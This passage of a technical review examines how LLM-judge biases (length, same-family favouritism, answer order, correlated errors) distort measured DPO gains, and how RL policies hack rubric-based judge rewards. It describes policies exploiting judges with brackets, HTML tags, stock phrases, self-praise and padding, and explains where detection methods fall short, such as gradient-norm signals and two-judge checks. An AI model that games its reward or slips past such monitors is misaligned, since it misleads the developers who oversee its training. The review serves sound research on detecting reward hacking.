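| Qwen3-4B | 16.65 → 18.89 | +2.24 | 4.81 → 7.45 | +2.64 |
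| Gemma-3-4B | 54.97 → 54.22 | −0.75 | 38.96 → 41.08 | +2.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.04 → 26.77 | +13.73 | 13.68 → 32.57 | +18.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.24 → 33.66 | +1.42 | 30.65 → 34.80 | +4.15 |

The corrected gain is larger than the raw one in all four cases, and for Gemma only the corrected gain is positive. The developers had already applied preference training or instruction tuning to the models, and Gemma's large correction suggests that it was already giving long answers before DPO.

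Part of the corrected gain comes from selecting the best run. He and colleagues trained each model with three values of β and kept the one with the best length-controlled score on the same benchmark. If three runs are equally good and have independent errors, the highest score is on average 0.85 standard errors above their true level, or about 1.5 points for a win-rate near 40%. That could account for much of Gemma's 2.12 points, but not for Mistral's 18.89.

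The choice of correction can also change which training data look best. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers from two small models. One set of labels always ranked the larger model's answer higher, and another used GPT-4o's preferences. The two sets agreed on 80.5% of the pairs and led to similar average scores over 11 benchmarks, 63.4 and 62.9. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels did markedly worse on length-controlled AlpacaEval but scored 4.7 points higher on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. Geng and colleagues think the length correction probably caused the lower AlpacaEval score, because that model's answers were about 200 characters longer. They do not report raw win-rates, which would show whether the ranking reverses without the correction.

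### Changing the judge model

Replacing the judge often preserves the ranking of models but changes the size of the win-rate gaps between them. Dubois and colleagues scored five models with judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. All three judges ranked the models identically, but the gap between an older GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 10.9 points under the GPT-4 judge, 3.8 under Claude 3 Opus and 5.4 under Mistral Large.

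Judges also tend to favour models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had open models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) answer 194 prompts and judge one another's answers, with each pair shown in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge scored its own answers.

Awuni and colleagues measured judges' favouritism towards their own model family by holding the answers fixed and comparing judges. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, a lift of 7.6 points. The lift was positive for all four families, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others does not control for answer quality, so a judge from the strongest family will look biased simply because that family's answers are better. That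 measure correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers.

Judges' preference for answers from their own family persisted after controls for length, style similarity and human verdicts on quality. On average, a judge gave each token of an answer from its own family about twice the probability it gave to tokens from other families. Adding this measure of familiarity to the regression cut the same-family effect by 61%, although the study does not establish that familiarity causes the preference.

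If a Qwen judge adds 7.6 points to a Qwen model's score both before and after DPO, the measured gain is unaffected. The lift distorts the gain only if training changes the size of the lift, for instance by moving the policy towards text that is more predictable to the judge. Preference data labelled by a model related to the judge could have this effect, though the Delta Learning result suggests otherwise, since GPT-4o's labels did not raise the score under AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge. Awuni and colleagues compared only finished models, so whether training changes the lift remains open.

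The make-up of a panel of judges also affects the results. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the contestants gave a different result from a panel balanced across the four families on 18.5% of comparisons. These judges were weak by current standards. They matched the consensus of two human annotators on 57.1% of items, while always giving the most common answer would have matched 42.1%.

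### Changing the order of the answers

In the same study, 55.4% of comparisons produced a different winner when the two answers swapped places. Random inconsistency cannot explain a rate above 50%. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. If it instead picks the first answer with probability $q$, regardless of content, they disagree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is at least one half. In this second case, Gemma's rate of 78.8% corresponds to picking the first answer about 88% of the time. Qwen had the lowest rate, at 42.1%.

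Stronger judges are more consistent, but even they struggle when answers are close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on two sets of answers, one from six models of very different ability and the other from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Inconsistency was about 200% higher on the second set, where even the best judges tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases. Nearby checkpoints of one DPO run resemble the second set, so comparing them head to head gives the judge the kind of comparison it handles least consistently. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed outside opponent may give more consistent verdicts, but it compares the checkpoints less directly.

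Judging each pair of responses in both orders and counting a reversed verdict as a tie removes the advantage of the first position, but it also shrinks real gains. Suppose DPO would raise the win-rate by 10 points under a judge that always decided by content. If the judge decides by position on half of the prompts, those prompts become ties and the measured gain is 5 points. Two judges with the same preferences can therefore produce different gains because one is less consistent. Developers should publish the reversal rate next to the win-rate, so that readers can tell whether a measured gain is small because the model improved little or because the judge often decided by position.

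### Why three judges are not three confirmations

A gain looks more convincing when several judges agree on it, but only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between judges' errors on pairs with trusted labels. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry roughly as much information as

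$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten open-model judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each agreed with 91–93% of the trusted labels on 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although they come from different companies, the three gave as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The error correlation between frontier judges and small open ones was only 0.07, so a mixed panel gives more independent evidence, but it is not necessarily more accurate. The three frontier judges reached 93.3% by majority vote, while a mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5%.

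Counting every vote as a separate observation makes a gain look more certain than it is. On one category of 100-pair samples, a test that pooled all votes found a significant difference in 79% of samples, and a test that treated each pair as one observation found a significant difference in 52%. For a DPO gain, each prompt should count as one observation, so ten verdicts on each of 805 prompts give 805 observations. The paired formula applies after averaging the judges' verdicts on each prompt.

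Reward models that serve as judges can also be inconsistent. In *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), leading reward models often changed their preference when someone rephrased both answers or altered their layout without changing the meaning. In one case, swapping the formats of the right and wrong answers to mathematics problems cut ranking accuracy from above 95% to 73%. A developer can test a DPO gain by having another model paraphrase the answers from before and after training, then judging them again. If the gain disappears, it depended on wording or layout.

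### Asking people

*Direct Preference Optimization* used both human judges and GPT-4 to compare Reddit summaries from DPO and other methods with those from a PPO model. GPT-4 received two sets of instructions, one asking only which summary was better and the other also asking which was more concise.

| Judge | Win-rate after supervised fine-tuning | Win-rate after DPO | DPO gain |
|---|---|---|---|
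| GPT-4, simple instruction | 27% | 47% | 20 points |
| GPT-4, instruction mentioning conciseness | 32% | 54% | 22 points |
| People | 43% | 58% | 15 points |

DPO's gain over the fine-tuned model holds with human judges but is somewhat smaller, at 15 points instead of 22. The human gain is based on 272 verdicts for DPO and 122 for the fine-tuned model, which give it a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference between 15 and 22 could be chance. The claim that DPO beats PPO is less robust. Human judges and GPT-4 with one instruction supported it, but GPT-4 put DPO below 50% when only the wording of the instruction changed.

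Human raters are imperfect judges too. On the DPO summaries, they agreed with one another 65% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 agreed with them. Feng and colleagues found that human raters gave inconsistent verdicts on about a third of pairs in complex tasks. Hu and colleagues found that human verdicts also depend heavily on length, with support for GPT-4's concise answers rising from 10.8% to 29.6% when the opponent's answers became similarly short. Using human raters therefore guards against biases specific to language-model judges, but not against biases that people share, such as favouring longer answers.

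### Tests with known answers

Tests that a program can score avoid the judge. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) argues that judges' preferences are a poor guide to performance on such tests. Across eight leading models, scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with a GPT-4 judge, correlated at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but at only 0.40 and 0.51 with two collections of tests that have known answers. These figures are rough because they cover only eight models, and they indicate a weak link rather than none.

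Their second experiment shows more directly what the judge responds to. They altered every answer from a DPO-trained model in one respect and had the judge score the answers again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an irritating, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. A policy could therefore become much less accurate during preference training and still gain in win-rate if its style improved.

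When the judge also rated separate qualities, its style ratings correlated with its overall verdicts at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness. The 0.999 correlation is weaker evidence, because the same judge gave both the ratings and the verdicts, and its overall preference may have influenced how it rated each quality.

Results from Geng and colleagues are more favourable to DPO. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on four preference datasets and ran the same tests each time. Three datasets paired a small model's answers with those of an even smaller one. The fourth was the much more expensive dataset made for Tülu 3, a successor to Tülu 2. The table's third column averages their ten benchmarks other than AlpacaEval, which cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, code and instruction following. The last column averages scores on three tests of whether the model resists prompts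 designed to get round its safety training.

| Preference data | Length-controlled win-rate | Ten tests with known answers | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.2 | 61.7 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 15.8 | 63.6 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 24.9 | 64.7 | 82.0 |
| Tülu 3 dataset | 32.8 | 66.1 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 36.1 | 66.1 | 74.7 |

Among models that share a starting point and a training method, whenever the length-controlled win-rate rises, the average score on tests with known answers stays the same or rises too. But the gains on the tests are much smaller and uneven. With the Tülu 3 data, the score rose by 11.4 points on a set of competition mathematics problems, did not change on a set of hard reasoning tasks and fell by 1.5 points on one coding test.

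Among these models, the higher the win-rate, the lower the resistance to jailbreaks. Geng and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training prompts, which all four datasets share, rather than DPO itself. AlpacaEval's ordinary requests could not have revealed the decline under any judge. Changing the judge tests whether a gain is real on the benchmark's prompts, but detecting damage that training has done elsewhere requires different prompts.

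### The experiment nobody has run

Large DPO gains have stayed positive under every change of judging procedure tried on them, including length control, human raters and tests with known answers, but their size has varied. Length matching alone cut the Tülu 2 gains by between a sixth and a third. Selecting among a few runs, changing the judge or correcting for length can each produce or remove a gain of two or three points, as Gemma's results show.

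We lack a study of how these changes affect over-optimisation. The DPO curves in which win-rate rises and then falls with KL divergence use either GPT-4 judges or a single reward model as the gold measure. If a judge favours longer answers, and answers grow longer as the policy drifts, win-rate under that judge could peak at a higher KL than win-rate under human raters. A KL budget calibrated with that judge would then let training run too long.

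A direct test could reuse the DPO checkpoints from the pilot runs that calibrate a KL budget. Each checkpoint would answer the same prompts, and several judges would compare its answers with opposing answers of both ordinary and matched length, seeing each pair in both orders. The judges should include both frontier and small open models, because their errors overlap least. People would judge a subset, and tests with known answers, along with jailbreak prompts, would catch problems the judges miss.

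Such a study needs more prompts than AlpacaEval has. Measuring a gain with a standard error of 0.75 points takes about 3,500 prompts if the verdict changes on a fifth of them. With fewer, a shift of 1.5 points, as in the matched-length test of Tülu 2, would be hard to tell from chance at any single checkpoint. The main result would be the KL at which each judge's curve peaks. If the peaks coincide, developers can calibrate a KL budget with the cheapest judge. Otherwise, the budget's reliability depends on the judge used to set it.

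## What happens when the training reward is itself a judge

Several groups have compared judges throughout GRPO training, a partial counterpart to the missing DPO experiment. In these runs a language-model judge supplies the reward because no program can check answers such as medical advice.

Many developers give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for each prompt. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

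$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets only the first and third criteria should get a reward of 0.7. If the judge wrongly marks the second as met too, the reward is 1.

### Scoring the same answers with two judges

The simplest way to detect a policy exploiting its judge is to have a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this for Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered prompts from a separate benchmark, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers against that benchmark's rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini,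 so developers can afford it for periodic checks but not for every training response.

In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, the training judge's and the stronger judge's scores first rose together. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The training reward averaged 98% on medicine and 95% on science over the last 200 steps, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought both runs were going very well.

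Yang and colleagues also measured the overclaim, the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. At step 600 of the medical run, the training judge accepted 87.7% of the criteria and the stronger judge 48.7%. The overclaim was 41.5%, while the stronger judge alone accepted 2.5%. Random grading errors would split more evenly between the two judges, so the training judge was systematically too lenient.

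### When curves part without a loss of quality

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge cannot produce this pattern. If each judge's score is the true quality plus a constant, the curves stay the same distance apart, so one cannot fall while the other rises.

The argument holds for constant biases, but judges' biases usually depend on what the responses look like. Suppose true quality stays at 50 while the share of answers that use a certain template grows from 10% to 90%. If the training judge adds 20 points for the template and the stronger judge deducts 10, the training judge's average score rises from 52 to 68 and the stronger judge's falls from 49 to 41. The policy has exploited the training judge, because its reward rose without any improvement, but the apparent drop in quality comes entirely from the stronger judge's penalty for the template. The stronger judge's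 score would still fall if true quality had risen by 5 points.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence would not hold if the bias changed with the responses. Their best support is the responses themselves, which a developer can check without trusting either judge. Late in ordinary training, the policy wrote mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on science tasks every response hit the length limit. A more direct test would be to rewrite answers from the peak checkpoint in the style of the final one, without changing their content, and see whether the stronger judge's score drops.

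If two judges share a flaw, no gap appears between their scores. Choosing a second judge from another company doesn't prevent this by itself. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language-model judges and decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge.

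### A flaw in the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from the rubric's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies served as a reference panel.

Exploitation was measured as the weighted share of criteria newly accepted by the training judge since the previous checkpoint that the whole panel rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medicine and from 63% to 75% on science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The weak judge made about seven times as many such errors, but both judges failed in the same ways. The most common error was accepting a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one.

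Even accurate grading did not guarantee better answers. The panel compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against those from the original model. With the rubric, its judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

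The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, disclaimer or format, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A policy can collect most of that reward by adding material. Two judges using such rubrics can agree perfectly while the answers get worse, so the checks should include a comparison without a rubric. That comparison also relies on model judges, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out that the panel shares errors with the training judges.

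They also propose a stopping signal that requires no second judge. The policy answers each prompt with the rubric in its instructions, and the program computes the average log-probability per token of those answers twice, with the rubric in view and without it:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}}\big]$$

With its sign reversed, this self-internalisation gap estimates the per-token KL divergence between the policy that sees the rubric and the policy that does not. If the two log-probabilities are −0.9 and −0.6, Δ is −0.3, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write unprompted what the rubric asks for. Within each of the four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising to the end, so it didn't indicate when to stop. But Δ is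 measured against the rubric, so it should be no better at detecting a bad rubric than the judges who use it.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random fraction $f$ of the criteria from the reward at each training step. The reward scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares those responses with one another. At least three criteria always remain, and evaluation uses the full rubric.

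Dropout makes narrow exploits a less reliable source of reward. Suppose one response beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. Both lead by 4 under the full rubric. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both lead by 2 on average, but the first response's lead is either 4 or 0, which makes its reward noisier (a standard deviation of 2, compared with 1 for the second). Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not established it as the mechanism.

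The table gives their results at 8 billion parameters. All columns except the second are averages over steps 400 to 600, and every score except the training reward comes from the separate benchmark.

| Task and dropout | Stronger judge's best score | Stronger judge's late score | Gap between judges | Overclaim | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
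| Medicine, 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 97.8 |
| Medicine, 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science, 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 | 96.3 |
| Science, 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. On science, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with 50% dropout, and 21.5 points without it. The peak scores with and without dropout differ little, so a developer who runs the two-judge check could keep the checkpoint from the peak and get most of dropout's benefit without changing the reward.

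The medical gains may be noise. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once, but they ran 50% dropout twice on medicine at 4 billion parameters. The late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The 3.1-point difference between the two runs with identical settings is larger than any medical gain they report. The science gains of 6 to 7 points at 8 billion parameters are more convincing.

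Rubrics often state one requirement several times, which weakens dropout. If three criteria are near-copies and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons, but the 2.8-point gain was measured against the weaker of two medical runs with ordinary dropout. The stronger run scored higher than Block Dropout.

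### Gradient norm as a warning

Every trainer already computes the gradient, so using it to check the reward avoids the cost of a second judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes that a large gradient norm (the gradient's length as a vector) indicates a region where the reward is unreliable.

The reasoning starts from pairs of similar answers. If two answers differ only in formatting and the judge scores them 1 and 5, at least one score must be wrong, provided that true quality changes smoothly. A policy at a sharp peak of the judge's reward tends to produce such pairs. The researchers therefore add a charge on the squared norm to the average reward $J$:

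$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - \gamma\, \|\nabla J(\pi)\|^2$$

To estimate the extra term, the trainer moves the parameters slightly along the gradient, computes the gradient again and compares the two gradients. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. The formal proof assumes a policy with continuous, normally distributed actions, which language models do not have, so the supporting evidence is mainly experimental.

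The main test is the run described earlier on school mathematics problems (the GSM8K dataset), in which the policy learned to get high scores from a small Qwen judge by using brackets and HTML tags. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began. The table compares test accuracy after training with the Qwen judge and after training with a rule that checks the answer.

| Training method | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge | 0.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, rule |
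|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Training against the judge without a penalty almost destroyed the larger model's ability to solve the problems. A KL penalty prevented the collapse, and a gradient penalty worked even better. With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty did not help and lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points, which fits the view that developers can drop it when rewards are checkable. The reward mattered more than the penalty, as both models did better with the rule and no penalty than with the judge and the best penalty.

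The gradient penalty also performed best with a reward model trained on general instructions. At 3 billion parameters, its win rate was 59.2%, against 52.8% for the KL penalty and 44.2% with neither penalty. But GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the preference labels and the final verdicts in that test, so bias in that model could have inflated any of these figures.

Gradient norm can be a misleading monitor because it can rise during healthy learning and stay low during hacking. In a summarisation run where the researchers periodically reset the KL penalty's reference model, the norm spiked after each reset, just as the reward was improving fastest. The researchers also warn that penalising the norm might steer the policy to a flat but wrong maximum, where a low norm would be falsely reassuring, although they did not observe this. For example, a judge might accept any answer that contains a certain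 stock phrase. Once the policy always writes that phrase, small parameter changes do not affect the reward, so the norm is small even though the answers are worthless.

Response length is a further complication. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) studied a related quantity, the gradient for a single response averaged over its tokens, and found that its norm is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the response's length. A response four times as long therefore has about half the gradient norm, even if the answer is no better. GRIFT, the detector of Wang, Pham and colleagues, avoids this problem by rescaling all gradient vectors to the same norm and comparing only their directions.

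### Planting a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which ones a policy has exploited and when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one bias at a time. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded each response against the rubric, and a second copy checked for a chosen habit. The training reward was the rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the habit was present. They logged the two parts separately to measure how much reward came from the habit.

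One study trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and on health questions, with four habits for each task. It dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses showing the habit had both passed their thresholds. It tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step.

| Task | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
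|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A rigid three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Praising its own answer | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Blessing phrases | | No hacking |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Praising its own answer | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | A rigid format | | No hacking |

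The odds ratio compares the odds of a habit appearing in good answers with the odds of it appearing in poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 20% of good answers and 30% of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58. Habits with low ratios took longest to emerge. Training on the real task probably reinforces habits that accompany good answers, which exposes the policy to the bonus sooner. This pattern comes from six runs. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the other two runs showed no hacking because the habits were rare in those settings, and that longer training might have produced it.

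The planted biases made the models worse. On a test of instruction following, the original model scored 31.7, the model trained without a bias scored 33.3, and the model rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7. But a developer who relied on win rate on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, would have chosen the self-praising model, which scored 10.5 against 8.5 for the model trained without a bias.

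Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking. It reads the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late responses, proposes a possible habit, writes code to count it and narrows down when it spread. Over the six runs with hacking, its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format habit, which spread so gradually that the reference onset ranged from step 301 to 443 depending on the thresholds. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 steps on average using the same underlying model. Two simpler monitors that examined sampled steps one at a time each missed three of the six cases. A polite closing phrase looks harmless at any single step, and only a comparison over time shows that it has become universal.

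The agent worked on completed logs, so it has not been shown to stop a run in progress. The comparison also covered only runs that contained hacking, so it does not measure the false alarm rate.

### Predicting the first loophole before training

A developer can also look for loopholes before training starts. *Which Loopholes Get Found* calls the predictor described earlier a pattern's exposure, the expected number of rewarded examples per training step:

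$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{acceptance rate}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, 256 in these experiments, and propensity is the pattern's share of the starting policy's responses. If the policy writes a lone opening bracket in 4% of its responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is 6.1. If the judge accepts another pattern 90% of the time but the policy writes it in only 1% of responses, the exposure is 2.3.

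The researchers tested 14 known patterns, including a bracket and the bare words "Thought process:", against seven judges. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems in 36 main runs, and the model exploited the judge in 12 of them. Exposure identified the first loophole in all 12, but acceptance rate alone identified it in 6 and propensity alone in 2.

Further runs tested predictions that the researchers had recorded before training. In six runs, they chose two patterns so that exposure gave a different prediction from either acceptance rate or propensity, and exposure correctly predicted the first loophole every time. In four others, they blocked one pattern by rule to imitate a patch to the judge. Exposure predicted correctly in three of these, and acceptance rate in none.

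A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy with all three random seeds, and a judge with 93.3% accuracy with one. The more accurate judge accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, while the other accepted it on 13%. Accuracy on ordinary answers does not measure how a judge treats the odd strings that a policy may discover.

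Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first loophole but not later ones. In several runs, a second pattern with a higher acceptance rate replaced the first. Once most responses in a group use the same exploit, only a pattern the judge accepts more often can earn an above-average reward.

Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy matched any of the 14 patterns, and runs from that policy showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The researchers then mixed the patterns into the fine-tuning data to make them more frequent. The 12 runs that did show exploitation started from just three checkpoints. The method also cannot rank a loophole that nobody has listed.

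Predicting when hacking takes over is harder than predicting which loophole comes first. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 coding runs with loopholes in the automatic checks. It found that a policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach onset, the point where half its responses were hacks. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt all shifted the onset. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model forecast the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the same recipe. These findings are compatible with using exposure to predict which loophole comes first, because exposure ranks loopholes within one training recipe, whereas the simulator compares recipes.

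Some language-model judges may do no harm as training rewards. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Because the rules are executable, a program can compute which reasons decided each case and score the explanations exactly. The study replaced this exact reward with seven kinds of flawed reward. A reward that checked only whether the cited reasons were sufficient reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67, because the policy padded its explanations with irrelevant reasons. A reward that checked only the final decision gave every response the same score, and the policy learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps. A language-model judge did as well as the exact reward.

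They explain the difference by how often each flawed reward prefers the worse of two explanations. A developer can measure this rate before training, using examples of known quality. GRPO compares responses within a group, so a judge that ranks them correctly still pushes the policy in the right direction, even if its scores are wrong. For open-ended answers, examples of known quality are hard to obtain, and they have to resemble what the policy will write after training has changed it.
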